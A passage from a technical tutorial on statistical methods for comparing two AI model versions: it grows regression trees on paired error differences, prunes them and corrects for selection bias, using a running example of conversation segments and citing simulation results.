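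They tested three versions on simulated data with 1,000 observations and six attributes, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. One version was ordinary CART applied to the loss. The other two grew the tree using the standardized score, but one chose the final, pruned tree by prediction error and the other by the scores of its splits. The table shows how often each version used only the right attributes and produced the right number of groups.

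| True groups | CART on the loss | Standardized score, pruned by prediction error | Standardized score, pruned by split scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (no differences) | 95.2% | 91.5% | 97.8% |
| Two, defined by one attribute | 91.3% | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| Four, defined by two attributes | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Four, with some attributes correlated | 3.7% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The results for four groups are less surprising given how small some of the differences between groups were. The simulation's formulas give the model an average squared error of 4 in one group, 5 in two and 8 in the fourth. With about 250 observations per group, the difference between 4 and 5 is less than two standard errors, so a tree will usually miss it. In the first four-group simulation, the version that pruned by split scores made too few splits in 91% of runs. The version that pruned by prediction error made too few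 splits in some runs and too many in others, and in 48% of runs it split on an attribute that had no effect. Relaxing the penalty on extra splits raised the best success rate only to 8.6%.

These percentages show that a tree can be good at avoiding false groups and still miss real ones. In the running example, the improvement on English medical conversations is the easiest to miss, because its split has a much lower standardized score than the split that isolates long non-English conversations. The percentages depend on the size of the differences and the amount of data, so they don't predict how often a tree on paired differences will succeed.

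### Why not use the new model's errors

A tree grown on the new model's errors alone would show the new model's error rate in each leaf instead of the change in error. In the running example, it would make the same three splits, but the English medical leaf would show an error rate of 4%, compared with 3% for other English conversations. A developer would probably think the update had introduced a weakness there, although the error rate had fallen from 6.5%.

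Medical statisticians distinguish between prognostic attributes, which predict how patients will do whichever treatment they receive, and predictive attributes, which predict how much difference the treatment will make. In *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects*, Loh, He and Man (2014) show how the two can be confused. They simulate a treatment that raises everyone's outcome by 2, and patients with a positive value of one attribute score 1 point higher with or without it. The attribute does not predict who benefits more, but one of their algorithms would still choose it with high probability, so they designed another to avoid the mistake. With paired data, subtracting one outcome from the other solves the problem directly.

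The same problem arises in marketing, where companies want to know which customers will respond because of a promotion. Radcliffe and Surry (2011), in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, report that the best variables for predicting an outcome are often not the best for predicting the change in it. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains shifts in a model's predictions, found a similar problem with how trees score their splits. A standard classification score does not directly measure how much of the shift a tree explains, so trees grown with it often left too much of the shift unexplained to be useful.

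### Why not compare two trees

Another approach is to grow a separate tree on each model's errors and compare the trees, but they will usually divide the inputs differently. In the running example, the old model's tree would split first on topic, because that model's error rate was 5.9% on medical conversations and 3.1% on the rest. The new model's tree would split first on language.

Suppose each tree makes two splits. The old model's tree has leaves for English medical, non-English medical and all other conversations, while the new model's tree has leaves for long non-English, short non-English and English conversations. Comparing the trees requires every pair of overlapping leaves, which gives six regions instead of the four groups that really differ. Subtracting the leaf averages also gives the wrong changes. For English medical conversations, the old tree predicts a 6.5% error rate and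 the new tree predicts 3.2% (its average for all English conversations), so the improvement appears to be 3.3 percentage points instead of the actual 2.5.

In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) counted the rules needed to describe where two models differ. They used 13 public datasets, with two pairs of classifiers for each, and limited the trees to six levels. Describing where two separate trees disagreed took an average of 337 rules. A joint tree, in which the two models share the same questions until their behavior diverges, needed 21. On a smaller set of comparisons, a single tree trained on whether the models' outputs differed needed about 10 rules, compared with 16 for the joint tree.

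The separate trees found more of the real disagreements than the joint tree in 22 of 26 comparisons, and they ranked well ahead of the single direct tree on a measure that combines precision and recall. In one comparison, where the models disagreed on 6% of inputs, the direct tree correctly identified none of the disagreements. However, the direct tree was a classification tree, which marks a leaf as different only if most of its inputs differ, so it can miss a leaf where 12% of pairs flipped. A regression tree on paired differences would show the average change in that leaf.

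Haldar and colleagues prefer the joint tree partly because it shows a difference between models in the context of each model's decisions. In their advertising example, a developer had adjusted a model that overestimated how many non-homeowners would respond to an advertisement. The joint tree showed that the adjusted model predicted a response from some non-homeowners outside the 25–34 age range for whom the original had predicted none. This context is harder to provide for a language model, because a tree built from a few recorded attributes can't reproduce how the model chooses its responses. The direct tree is simpler for finding groups where the error rate changed.

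### Leaf size and rare errors

The minimum leaf size limits how small a segment the tree can find. With a minimum of 500 pairs in the growing set, the tree could not isolate the 300 long non-English conversations. Its best split on length would add about 200 shorter conversations, diluting the rise from 8 points to 4.8. But if the minimum is too low, the tree produces leaves whose apparent changes are mostly due to chance. If 1.5% of pairs worsen everywhere, about 4% of groups of 50 will have three or more worsened pairs, and a search through hundreds of groups will find several of these.

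In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) tested minimum leaf sizes on trees that predict where a classifier and its retrained version disagree. In one experiment on electricity-pricing data, they added a small amount of random noise to the data for retraining. With no minimum leaf size, the tree produced an average of 61.5 rules for where the models disagreed, which caught 39% of the real disagreements. Requiring each leaf to hold at least 1% of the data reduced this to two rules, which caught 25%, and a 10% minimum left no rules. When the researchers instead shifted some of the data abruptly, the disagreements were concentrated in fewer places. The 1% minimum then cut the rules from 45 to 7.5, while the share of disagreements caught fell only from 84% to 82%.

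Rida and colleagues' trees predict disagreement in either direction, so they can't show whether a segment got better or worse. A segment with 6% of pairs worsened and 6% improved would look the same as one with 12% worsened and none improved. The signed paired difference distinguishes these two cases.

One way to set the minimum leaf size is to start from the estimation set, which must later be used to measure the change in each leaf. In the running example, the estimation set is half the size of the growing set, so a leaf with 200 growing pairs will have about 100 estimation pairs. With the variance found in long non-English conversations, that is enough to detect a change of 9.4 points with 80% power. Requiring 280 growing pairs would make the 8-point change detectable, but the segment has only 300 on average and would sometimes fall below the minimum by chance. A minimum of 200 is therefore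 a reasonable compromise.

Athey and Imbens address a similar concern in the score itself by subtracting a penalty for the variance that small leaves will have in the estimation set. They say the penalty makes very little difference for ordinary prediction, which is the case closest to a tree grown on paired differences.

Small leaves also cause a problem for the standardized score. If 3% of pairs flip, 22% of groups of 50 will contain no flips. When one side of a split has no flips, its estimated variance is zero, and the formula treats its average as exact. Using the variance of the whole group before the split avoids this, but the score then no longer accounts for one side being noisier than the other.

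No leaf size will help when errors are very rare. At the rate of harassment that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, 6,000 conversations would contain about three errors, and the tree's splits would reflect only what those three happened to have in common. A developer can add many more conversations or combine related types of error into one score. The grader could also rate severity on a scale, so that the tree can use responses that became worse without crossing the threshold for an error. The tree would then split on changes in average severity, which may occur in different groups from changes in the error rate.

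### Attributes with many values

The search favors attributes that can be split in many ways, because each possible split is another chance for a lucky result. As Loh and colleagues explain, a numeric attribute with k different values allows k − 1 splits, but a categorical attribute with k values allows 2^(k−1) − 1. If the developer in the running example had recorded 20 separate languages, there would be 524,287 ways to divide them into two sets.

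With the squared-error score, CART can find the best division quickly by sorting the languages by their average change and trying only 19 cut points. This saves computing time but does not reduce the role of luck, because the result is still the best of all 524,287 possible divisions. If the 20 languages were equally common and the update affected them all alike, the best division would have a standardized score of about 13 on average, which is higher than the 12.2 for the real difference between English and non-English conversations.

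To measure this bias, Loh and colleagues simulated two attributes unrelated to the outcome and recorded which one each method chose. An unbiased method would choose each half the time. Of the four existing methods they could compare, two favored the attribute with more possible splits and two favored the one with fewer. Their own algorithms avoided most of the bias by first choosing the attribute with a statistical test, adjusted for its number of categories, and only then searching for the best place to split it.

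This correction may go too far when there are real effects to find. *Enhanced Survival Trees* (2025) reports that methods that treat all attributes equally when none matters can be less likely to choose an attribute with many values when some attributes do matter. It proposes finding the best split for each attribute and then comparing those splits on a validation sample, where a split that scored well by chance has no built-in advantage.

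The simplest protection is to group the categories before looking at the results. A developer might combine languages that share a script or that had similar amounts of training data. The same applies to exact dates, user locations and detailed topic labels.

### What a greedy search can miss

CART is a greedy algorithm. It takes the best split available at each step and never goes back to change it, so later splits depend on earlier ones. *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* makes the same point about trees in clinical trials.

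In the running example, a rough calculation suggests that random variation would put topic ahead of language at the first split in about one sample in four. The tree would then divide the 300 long non-English conversations into 240 on other topics and 60 about medicine. With a minimum leaf size of 200, it could still isolate the 240, but the 60 would have to share a leaf with short non-English medical conversations. Their 8-point rise would then appear as an average rise of 2 points, and the developer would think the problem was narrower than it is.

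The search for splits can fail completely when two attributes matter only in combination. Suppose half the conversations involve code and half use a search tool, and the two are independent. The new model's error rate rises 5 points when both or neither is true, and falls 5 points when only one is. Splitting on code gives an average change of zero on each side, and so does splitting on search tool use. Both splits therefore have a gain of zero, and almost any irrelevant attribute will beat them by chance. Yet after a split on either one, splitting on the other would separate groups whose changes differ by 10 points.

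Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is common enough to matter. In the running example, splitting on length separates the changes by only 1.6 points at the root, but by 8 points among non-English conversations. A developer who suspects that a particular combination matters, such as "code and search together", can record it as a single attribute. The algorithm can also look two splits ahead by scoring pairs of questions. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are only 190 pairs, though each one adds another opportunity for a chance result. Growing the tree fully before pruning also helps, because the right pair of splits may still appear further down.

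### Metrics with no value for a single input

Some performance measures do not assign a score to each input, so CART has no paired differences to use. One example is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which developers often use to evaluate classifiers. For a classifier that detects harmful requests, the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so calculating it requires at least one request of each kind.

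Zhang and colleagues' standardized score can handle such measures because it needs only an estimate for each side of a split and the variance of the difference. To compare two classifiers, the developer would calculate the change in AUC on each side and estimate its variance by repeatedly resampling the inputs, keeping both classifiers' scores for each input together. But the changes in the leaves would no longer add up to the overall change, because the overall AUC also compares harmful requests in one leaf with harmless requests in another, which no leaf's AUC does.

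Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts a person's risk of developing lung cancer within six years. They used data from 48,909 participants in a US screening trial and allowed at most three levels of splits and no fewer than 500 people in a leaf. Because the choice of the final tree depended on a random division of the data, they repeated it with 1,000 random seeds. For 70% of the seeds, the chosen tree had no splits, and the model's AUC for the whole group was 0.68 on separate test data. They concluded that its AUC did not vary substantially between groups. The other 30% of seeds produced trees with splits, so a developer who used only one seed could have reported segments even though most seeds produced none.

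They found much clearer differences in COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. They measured its specificity, the share of people not arrested again within two years whom the score had rated as low risk. Specificity was about 0.9 for people over 37 with no more than three prior offenses. It was below 0.3 for people with 15 or more prior offenses and for people aged 37 or under with seven to 14.

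Where possible, it is easier to use a measure that gives each input its own score. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the developer can take the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Subtracting the old classifier's value from the new one's gives a paired difference for each input. This measures something slightly different from the AUC, because it also penalizes a classifier whose probabilities are too high or too low even when it ranks the requests correctly.

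## Pruning the tree on data it has not seen

A fully grown tree fits noise as well as real changes. In the running example, a minimum leaf size of 200 would allow as many as 19 leaves for the 3,840 non-medical English conversations in the growing set, although nothing changed in that group. About 3% of pairs flip by chance, so the measured change in a leaf of 200 has a standard error of 1.2 points. Even with random splits, the worst of the 19 leaves would typically show a rise of about 2.3 points, almost as large as the real 2.5-point improvement on English medical conversations. Because splits are chosen to maximize differences, the false changes would be larger still.

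The developer can't use the growing set to decide which splits to trust, because a split never raises the squared error on the data used to choose it, even when it only fits noise. *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models* (2024) reports that growing a large tree and cutting it back tends to work better than growing a small one directly. Stopping early could lose the language split, for example, and with it the stronger split below.

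### A penalty for each leaf

The standard way to cut a tree back is cost-complexity pruning, which also comes from the 1984 CART book. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, define the cost of a tree T as

cost = R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

R(T) is the tree's error on the growing set, and α is a penalty that the developer can vary. When α is zero, the full tree has the lowest total of error and penalty. As α rises, branches that reduce the error by less than the penalty they add drop out, until only the root is left. A branch that has dropped out never returns at a higher α, so each tree in the sequence is a pruned version of the one before. This gives the developer a short list of candidate trees instead of every possible way of pruning the full tree.

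The algorithm averages the gains of all the splits in each branch and removes the branch with the lowest average. It then recalculates the averages for the remaining tree and repeats.

Suppose the developer had set the minimum leaf size at 50, and the tree had also picked out 60 non-medical English conversations with prompts of one to five words. In the growing set, five of these pairs worsened and none improved, an apparent rise of 8.3 points. Only about one in 500 groups of this size would have five or more worsened pairs by chance, but the tree searches through far more than 500 groups. Of the 30 conversations in the pruning set with prompts this short, none worsened and one improved.

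The table shows the sequence of trees. It leaves out all other chance splits and the sampling noise in the real groups. Penalties and errors are in squared percentage points per input.

| Penalty α | Leaves | Removed at this step | Error on the pruning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.68 | 5 | Nothing | 398.1 |
| 0.68 to 0.80 | 4 | Short prompts | 396.8 |
| 0.80 to 1.70 | 3 | English medical | 397.6 |
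| Above 1.70 | 1 | Language and number of turns | 401.0 |

The false leaf's gain in the growing set (0.68) is close to that of the real split on English medical conversations (0.80). In the pruning set, keeping the false leaf raises the error, because the tree predicts a rise of 8.3 points and the actual change is a fall of 3.3. Keeping the medical split lowers the error, so the tree with four leaves is the best of the candidates.

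Pruning removes the last two splits together. The language split gains only 1.00, but the split below it, on number of turns, gains 2.40, so the branch averages 1.70 per split.

### Cross-validation and the one-standard-error rule

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, notes that no formula gives a rigorously justified penalty for trees, so developers usually let held-out data choose it. A separate pruning set is the simplest way. Cross-validation uses the data more fully, by letting every pair help both to grow trees and to test them. In the running example, it would work as follows:

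1. Grow a tree on all 9,000 growing and pruning pairs, and find the ranges of α that give different pruned trees.
2. Choose a typical α from each range. Therneau and Atkinson use the geometric mean of the two ends, which for the range from 0.80 to 1.70 is 1.17.
3. Divide the pairs into ten groups, keeping each user's conversations together.
4. Leave out one group, grow a new tree on the other nine, prune it at each typical α, and measure the error of each version on the group left out. Do this for all ten groups.
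5. Add up the errors for each α, and prune the original tree using the α with the lowest total.

The ten temporary trees may all have different splits, so cross-validation tests a level of pruning rather than the particular segments in the final tree. Hadjipantelis and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping one tree fixed and scoring its pruned versions on each held-out group. This is a weaker check because the held-out pairs have already helped choose the splits.

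Therneau and Atkinson describe a common refinement, the one-standard-error rule. The error usually drops sharply as the first splits are added and then stays nearly flat over a wide range of tree sizes, so chance partly determines which size has the lowest error. The rule is to treat every tree whose error is within one standard error of the minimum as equally good and pick the smallest.

With paired differences, this rule can remove every real segment, because the standard error reflects all the flips that no attribute predicts. On the 3,000 pruning pairs, the standard error is about 36 squared points, while the three real splits together lower the error by only 4.2. The rule would prune the tree to a single group, and the developer would conclude that nothing had changed.

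A better version compares the trees' errors input by input, so that the error common to all the trees cancels. The reduction of 4.2 then has a standard error of about 2.4, so the single group falls outside the one-standard-error limit. The tree without the medical split has an error 0.80 above the minimum, with a standard error of 0.78, so pruning only just keeps the medical split.

### A penalty for each split

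Split complexity starts from the standardized scores of the splits instead of the tree's prediction error:

split complexity = (sum of the scores of all splits) − λ × (number of splits)

The developer sends the pruning pairs down the tree that the growing set produced, recalculates each split's score from the new data, and keeps the pruned tree with the highest value. *Causal Interaction Trees* (2020), which describes this procedure for finding groups of patients who respond differently to treatment, suggests choosing λ from the distribution the score would have if the two sides of the split did not differ. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 3.84. *Node Splitting SVMs for Survival Trees* (2025) uses values between 2 and 4, and Zhang and colleagues use 4 by default.

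In the running example, the pruning set is half the size of the growing set, so the real splits' scores are about half as high on it.

| Split | Score, growing set | Score, pruning set | Less a penalty of 4 | Less a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English or English | 12.2 | 6.1 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Six or more turns (non-English) | 15.5 | 7.8 | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Medical or not (English) | 8.3 | 4.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
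| Prompt of one to five words | 5.4 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |

A penalty of 4 keeps all three real splits, but the medical one barely passes, and a penalty of 5 removes it. Both penalties remove the false leaf, although its score in the growing set was higher than either.

*Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (Nakamura, 2026) gives a simple way to find the best pruned tree for a fixed penalty. Starting at the bottom of the tree, the method calculates each split's value as its score minus the penalty, plus the value of any branches kept below it. It keeps the split if this value is positive and otherwise removes it along with everything below it. A weak split can therefore stay because of a strong one below it. With a penalty of 6.5, the language split's score would be 0.4 below the penalty, but the score of the split on number of turns beneath it would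 be 1.3 above, so both would stay.

These scores do not account for sampling noise, which matters a lot at this sample size. The next table gives the approximate chance that a split's score on a real pruning set would exceed the penalty.

| Penalty | A false split | English medical | Non-English, six or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 74% | 92% |
| 3 | 8% | 62% | 85% |
| 4 | 5% | 52% | 78% |
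| 5 | 3% | 42% | 71% |

A false split rarely passes, because pruning tests only the one question already chosen on the growing set, rather than searching thousands for the best. But the full tree could have more than 20 false splits, and with a penalty of 4, about one of them would score highly enough by luck. Pruning would often remove it anyway, because the splits above it are usually false too and do not score highly enough to keep the branch.

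A stricter penalty is also more likely to remove real splits, as the chances for the medical split show. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the penalty in their simulations. One penalty they tried was the logarithm of the size of the test data. With 3,000 pruning pairs, this penalty would be 8.0, enough to remove all three real splits.

### When a change reverses direction

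A squared score is the same whether the difference between two groups is positive or negative. If four of the 30 short-prompt conversations in the pruning set had improved and none had worsened, the split's score of 4.6 would exceed a penalty of 4, so the split would be kept. The method would count the pruning result as support for the split even though errors in this leaf rose by 8.3 points in the growing set and fell by 13.3 points in the pruning set.

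Prediction error doesn't have this problem, because a tree that predicts a rise does badly when errors fall. With split complexity, the developer can get the same protection by setting a split's score to zero whenever the difference between its two sides reverses direction from one set to the other. This also halves the chance that a false split will pass.

### Trees that stop when a test fails

The main alternative to pruning is to test each split for statistical significance and stop growing when the test fails. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, in *ctree*, describe the best-known method of this kind, the conditional inference tree, which they introduced in 2006. They designed it to address two weaknesses of CART: its tendency to fit noise, and its preference for attributes that can be split in many ways. At each group, the algorithm

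1. tests whether the outcome is related to any of the attributes, and stops if it finds no significant relationship;
2. otherwise chooses the attribute with the smallest p-value;
3. finds the best place to split that attribute, and repeats the process on both sides.

The tests compare the observed relationship with what would appear if the outcomes were shuffled among the inputs. In simple cases, the algorithm can calculate the result of all possible shuffles from a formula. Because it tests several attributes, it also corrects each p-value from p to 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m is the number of attributes. With 20 attributes, the original p-value must be below about 0.0026 for the corrected one to be below 0.05.

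The trees that Seibold and colleagues use to find groups of patients stop splitting in a similar way. The method fits a model of the treatment's effect to all the patients in a group, then tests whether that effect, or the patients' underlying outcome, varies with any attribute.

A tree with its own stopping rule needs no pruning set, so it can use all 9,000 pairs to look for splits. With 20 attributes, it would find the English medical split about 87% of the time once it had separated English from non-English conversations. Pruning with a penalty of 4 would keep that split only about 52% of the time, even if the tree had found it on the growing set.

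Stopping early can miss a real difference that lies beneath a split that looks unimportant. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) compared CART with conditional inference trees on simulated data with 200 observations, ten attributes and three levels of real splits. When the difference at the second level was small, the conditional inference trees usually stopped after one split and missed the larger difference below. CART more often built trees with all three levels.

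The code-and-search example from the previous section is an extreme case. Neither attribute alone is related to the change, so a conditional inference tree would nearly always stop at the root. A fully grown CART tree might split on one of them by chance and then on the other, and pruning would keep the whole branch because the leaves at the bottom have high scores.

### The unfairness tree

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) adapts conditional inference trees to find groups of patients for whom a medical risk model is less accurate. Neher and Wolfson call the result an unfairness tree but stress that a difference in accuracy is not necessarily unfair. The paper examines a single model, so its results do not directly measure how well the method would find changes between two models.

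Their test sorts patients by one attribute, such as age, and keeps running totals of the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted risk so far. If the model is equally accurate at every age, the two totals rise together. The test statistic is the largest gap between them. To see how large a gap chance would produce, Neher and Wolfson shuffle the pairs of outcome and prediction among the patients 500 times. The tree splits on the attribute with the smallest p-value if that p-value is below 0.05 after correction, and it can have at most five levels.

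They tested the method on simulated patients with ten attributes. They started with each patient's true risk and distorted it for two overlapping groups, most strongly for patients in both. They used five sample sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 and repeated each simulation 500 times. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients with moderately correlated attributes.

| Distortion | Made any split | Used a right attribute | Found the right combination |
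|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | | |
| Small | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, and detection improved with more patients. The method reliably detected large distortions but usually failed to identify the combination of attributes behind them. When the distortion was small, nearly half of the trees that split used none of the right attributes, so a significant result did not mean the tree had found the right group.

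Some distortions were much harder to find than others. When Neher and Wolfson distorted the predictions only for patients who would have the event without treatment, even a large distortion produced a split in just 16.6% of simulations. The figure was 62.6% when they distorted the predictions only for patients who would not have the event without treatment.

They then applied the method to 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in the early 1990s. The patients had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs, streptokinase or tPA. They used 20% of the data to fit six models that predict death within 30 days, another 60% to grow the trees, and the remaining 20% to check the results. Since a drug can make a sound prediction look wrong by preventing a death, they compared each prediction with an estimate of what would have happened on streptokinase.

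The six models had similar overall AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found groups in which their predictions were too high or too low. One of the more detailed models underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease. It overestimated the risk for 5,993 US patients without severe heart failure. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure appeared in the trees for most models. The groups' errors in the data used to find them correlated strongly with their errors in the test data. Excluding leaves with fewer than 50 patients struck a good balance between stable results and keeping most of the groups.

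To compare two AI models, a developer could replace deaths with the new model's errors and predicted risk with the old model's errors. The test uses each group's share of the total, so it detects only relative changes. If the new model halved the error rate in every group, the two running totals would still match and the tree would make no split, even though the groups with the highest error rates had improved by many more percentage points than the others. A tree grown on paired differences could separate those groups from the rest.

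### Choosing between stopping and pruning

Stopping by significance mainly protects against reporting segments when none exist. If the update affected every group equally, the corrected test at the root would produce a false split only about 5% of the time, however many attributes the developer had recorded. The protection is weaker further down the tree. Neher and Wolfson note that their correction applies to each group separately and doesn't limit the chance that a particular attribute will appear somewhere in the finished tree.

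Pruning on separate data tests whether a split found in one sample also works in another. It can keep a weak split that leads to a strong one, but it leaves less data for growing the tree and for pruning it. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, trees grown on half the data included fewer of the real splits than trees grown on all of it.

A developer can also combine significance testing with pruning. Hadjipantelis and colleagues' software offers an optional significance test while the tree grows, then prunes the tree by cross-validation. A lenient test makes more sense here, because a strict one would again stop the tree from growing too early.

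If many conversations are available, pruning on separate data is better for finding combinations such as long non-English conversations. With a few hundred pairs, a conditional inference tree wastes less data, but finding no splits is then only weak evidence that the change is similar across conversations.

### What pruning cannot fix

The pruning set is new data only the first time it is used. If the developer prunes a tree, doesn't like the result, changes the attributes or the minimum leaf size, and tries again, false splits get another chance to pass. A false split has about a 5% chance of passing a penalty of 4 on one attempt. With ten unrelated false splits, the chance that at least one passes is 37%. The attempts would normally overlap, which lowers this figure, but the developer is still using the pruning set to search for splits. The developer should therefore choose the penalty,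 the attributes and the minimum leaf size before looking at the pruning set. Nakamura's tests of surviving splits also require the penalty to be chosen without using the outcomes.

Pruning also doesn't remove the bias from the measured changes in the leaves, because it selects which splits survive. The medical split survives a penalty of 4 in only about half of all possible pruning sets, mostly those in which chance has exaggerated the difference. In the sets where it survives, the measured difference between medical and other English conversations would average about 3.4 points instead of the true 2.5. The problem is worse when the same data are used to grow the tree, prune it and measure the changes. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations of this case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 41% to 89% of the time, depending on the level of the tree and the quantity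 being estimated.

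## Measuring the change in segments chosen after looking

The exaggeration that remains after pruning is called selection bias. It arises whenever the same data are used to choose a segment and to measure its change. Segments tend to stand out when chance exaggerates any real change, so the real change is usually smaller than the measured one.

Suppose a developer compares two models on 20 segments of 150 pairs each, and nothing has changed in any of them. If 3% of pairs flip, the measured change in each segment has a standard error of 1.4 points. The largest apparent regression among the 20 will average about 2.6 points. If the segments are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is

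1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The chance that at least one shows a "significant" regression, as opposed to an improvement, is 40%.

A tree is more likely than 20 tests to produce a false result because it searches far more segments. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 segments defined by one answer, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three. These segments overlap heavily, so their results aren't independent, but they still give many more chances of a false result than 20 tests do. Numeric attributes widen the search further because the tree can choose where to split them. If nothing has changed, trying every cut point in the middle 80% of a finely graded attribute, such as prompt length, will produce at least one split with a p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time.

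Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this effect on trees in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of methods for the problem. When there were no real differences to find, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for a group chosen by the tree contained the true value only 36% of the time. The figure was 89% with medium differences and 91% with large ones. When differences are large, the tree chooses the same groups in almost every sample, so chance has little effect on the choice. Selection bias is therefore most dangerous when an update has changed little or nothing.

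### Star signs in a heart attack trial

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988. Among about 17,000 patients, aspirin reduced deaths from vascular causes over five weeks by 23%. The researchers also published results by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among patients born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard error of 13 points, and to reduce them by 28% among everyone else, with a standard error of 5.

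An ordinary significance test would not have caught the mistake. The gap between the two groups was 37 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.008. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had chosen Gemini and Libra before looking at the data. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs from twelve, and correcting for that by multiplying the p-value by 66 gives about 0.5.

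The error is obvious with star signs because nobody expects them to matter. But if a tree picks out short prompts about cooking, a developer could probably think of a reason why the new model handles them badly, and that explanation would make a chance result more convincing.

### Honest estimates

The simplest remedy is to measure the change on an estimation set, which is data that was not used to choose the segments. Athey and Imbens call this honest estimation. Once the tree is final, each leaf is a fixed rule, such as "non-English with six or more turns". The developer applies these rules to the estimation set and uses the usual formulas to calculate the average change in each leaf and its standard error.

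Athey and Imbens tested this on simulated experiments with 2, 10 or 20 attributes. The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect in a leaf when they used the kind of tree they recommend.

| Attributes | Same data for choosing and measuring | Honest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 81–83% | 89–90% |
| 20 | 80–81% | 90% |

Across all four kinds of tree they tried, the range was 74% to 89% without honest estimation and 89% to 92% with it.

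The drawback is that each step has less data. With 1,000 observations in total, a tree that used all of them for both steps had a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower than an honest tree that used 500 for each. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) finds that honest estimation also often reduces the accuracy of causal forests, which average many trees to predict the effect on each individual, and argues against adopting it without checking. That is a good argument when the aim is prediction, but a developer who wants to state how much errors rose in a particular segment needs a trustworthy interval more than a lower prediction error.

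In the running example, the estimation set holds a quarter of the 12,000 pairs, so its intervals are twice as wide as they would be with all the data. For long non-English conversations, the margin of error is 5.4 points instead of 2.7.

Honest estimation also can't correct a badly drawn segment. If the leaf mixes affected and unaffected conversations, the estimation set will give an unbiased estimate of the average change across the leaf, which is smaller than the change in the affected conversations.

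### Correcting for the number of leaves

Testing several leaves still raises the chance of a false positive. If nothing has changed in any of four leaves, the probability that at least one honest estimate is significant at the 5% level is 19%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value by the number of leaves. The multiplier is only four here, even if the search covered thousands of segments, because it never used the estimation set.

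The developer could instead test every possible segment on all the data and correct for the number of segments tested. Suppose the 20 yes-or-no attributes include the three that matter in the running example. With all 12,000 pairs and a correction for 9,920 segments, the interval for long non-English conversations would run from 1.7 to 14.3 points. With only the estimation set and a correction for four leaves, it runs from 1.1 to 14.9. The larger correction therefore widens the interval slightly less than setting aside three quarters of the data does, at least for a change this large. The improvement on English medical conversations would not be statistically significant with either method.

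However, a developer who corrects for the whole list would be overconfident mainly when reporting the wrong segment. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates in which only one had a real effect, and calculated a corrected 90% interval for whichever candidate had the highest measurement. The intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had the highest measurement. An honest estimate avoids this problem because its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the right segment was chosen.

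Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false claim, which makes it very strict when there are many leaves. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported segments in which nothing changed. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups in which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, also controls this rate. It searches for groups in one part of the data, tests them on another, and applies a correction that remains valid when the groups overlap.

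Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when a tree has dozens of leaves and a few false leads would do little harm. It matters less with four leaves. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the most common way to control this rate, gives English medical conversations in the running example an adjusted p-value of 0.06, compared with 0.12 under Bonferroni.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled data

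Another way to account for the search is to see what it finds when there is nothing to find. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) does this for groups that a model treats unfairly. Applied to a tree, the method has four steps:

1. Run the full search on the real data and record the score of the best segment.
2. Shuffle the labels so that no real effect remains.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, including the pruning, and record the best score again.
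4. Do this about 1,000 times. The real result is significant at the 5% level if it beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

The collection of shuffled results is called a permutation null. It accounts for every cut point and combination without anyone counting them, but only if each repetition includes every choice the developer made using the data. Testing just the winning segment on shuffled data, without repeating the search, would leave selection bias in place.

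Which labels to shuffle depends on the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | What to shuffle | What a low p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| The two models behave alike on every input | The old and new labels within each pair | The models behave differently on some inputs |
| The change is unrelated to the recorded attributes | The paired differences among the inputs | The pattern of change depends on the attributes |

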